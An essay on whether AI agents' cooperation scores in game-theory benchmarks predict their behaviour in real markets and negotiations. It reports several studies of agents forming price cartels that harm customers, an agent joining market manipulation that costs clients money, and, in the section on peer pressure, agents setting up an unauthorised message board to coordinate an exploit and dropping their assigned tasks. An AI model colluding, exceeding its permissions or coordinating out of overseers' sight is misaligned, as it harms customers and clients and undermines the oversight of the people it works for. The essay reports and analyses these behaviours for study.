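A payoff table lists only the players' payoffs, so it leaves out effects on anyone else. Suppose two sellers play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping prices high. They earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, so mutual cooperation earns them 4 more points in total. If their customers lose 6 points as a result, the sellers and customers together are 2 points worse off, even though the sellers' cooperation rate is 100 per cent.

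AI agents have fixed prices in several simulations. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game in which each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and without one they matched each other's public prices to the penny. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards. Cooperation would have harmed nobody in that game, whereas it harmed customers in the pricing game, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

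Claude Opus 4.6 also formed a price cartel in a competition between simulated vending-machine businesses, Futurism reported. Andon Labs, the company behind the competition, found that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations (*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*). In a later competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). Selling below that price would lower GPT-5.6 Sol's cooperation score if the score counted only dealings between sellers, although customers benefited. The main benchmark's headline score is the agent's money at the end of a simulated year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, so a successful cartel can improve the score.

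*A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026) tested whether wording affects an agent's willingness to join such a scheme. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, played a silver trader at Deutsche Bank in a simulation built from chats in a real price-fixing lawsuit. Its job was to serve clients, manage risk and maximise profit. In each episode, another bank, UBS, made six requests for help moving the price. Some clients had stop-loss orders, which trade automatically when the price reaches a set level, so moving the price could cost them money.

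Margolin ran ten episodes with each of five wordings. Going along meant trading in the direction that UBS had asked for.

| Wording | What UBS added to its first request | Requests the agent went along with | Clients' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | 3 of 60 (5%) | $0.76 million |
| Gain | Both banks profit if the price falls | 6 of 60 (10%) | $1.21 million |
| Credit | The same, and the agent's help will make it happen | 11 of 60 (18%) | $1.27 million |
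| Loss | Both banks lose if the price stays up | 15 of 60 (25%) | $1.77 million |
| Blame | The same, and the agent is the one who must change that | 20 of 60 (33%) | $2.81 million |

Margolin's statistical tests treat each episode as one observation, and the difference between neutral wording and blame is still very unlikely to be due to chance. That difference came almost entirely from the start of the episodes. With the loss and blame wordings combined, the agent went along with most of the first two requests in each episode (31 of 40) but few of the later ones (4 of 80). The requests always came in the same order, so the later ones may have been harder to join.

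It isn't clear what a high cooperation rate in games would predict for this agent. If the rate measures readiness to go along with a partner, a high scorer should join UBS more often. If it measures concern for everyone affected, a high scorer should refuse, because the clients lose. If it measures reciprocity, the agent's choice should depend on how UBS has treated it so far. A two-player prisoner's dilemma can't separate these motives, because the only other person affected is the partner. Adding a third person who loses whenever the two players cooperate would be a simple way to separate the first two.

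Pressure can also come from several agents at once. When a second bank backed UBS's requests, the agent under the credit wording went along with 40 per cent of them, up from 18 per cent. Margolin also describes a July 2026 evaluation by METR in which agents with separate tasks set up an unauthorised message board and used it to organise a joint exploit. Some abandoned their own tasks to take part, and one listed "peers doing it" among its reasons. These agents cooperated well if cooperation is judged by how much agents help their partners.

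### Agents with real goods and money

Companies already use AI agents to settle terms and close deals with suppliers, according to *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations have adopted A2A, a common standard for communication between agents. It points out that the standard governs how messages travel but not how agents bargain.

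Well-designed rules also do not ensure that every model behaves the same way. Albayaydh and Zhao ran an auction in which bidders do best by bidding exactly what an item is worth to them. One model did so in all 30 trials, while the other bid close to the true value but matched it exactly in only 3.3 per cent of trials.

The most detailed experiment with real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking the employees for approval, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Anthropic measured deals, prices and satisfaction but not a cooperation rate, which is hard to define here because an agent that accepts a low price benefits the buyer at the expense of the seller it represents.

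The experiment does include two models that also played Affonso's games, where Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 70.4 per cent of choices and Haiku 4.5 in 39.8 per cent. In parallel markets that didn't lead to real exchanges, Anthropic randomly assigned each person one of the two models. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The game scores rank the models correctly if cooperation means reaching agreements, but in reverse if it means leaving more for the other side. Two models are too few to test whether game scores predict either kind of cooperation.

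Instructions may also affect agents less in these markets than in matrix games. Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale, or on prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher prices these employees had asked for. In matrix games, much smaller changes of wording have changed cooperation by tens of percentage points. The market was small enough that a modest effect could have gone undetected, but a larger follow-up gave similar evidence. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent agents to trade books for them, and Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the results of negotiations more than the instructions did.

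Project Swap also shows how uncertain payoffs are in real use. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books matched its owner's on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about what people wanted, a weakness that games with stated payoffs cannot measure.

An AI agent can also lose money by being accommodating. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded an AI shopkeeper in their newsroom to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). A model that cooperates even with players who always defect would score well in many games but could give away goods like this if it ran a shop.

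None of these sources reports how often a model with a game score cooperated in live use. Public logs don't yet provide this data. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It measured how activity and attention spread, which doesn't require defining a cooperative post. A company's own records would be more useful if they showed which model handled each order, what it promised the supplier and whether it kept the promise.
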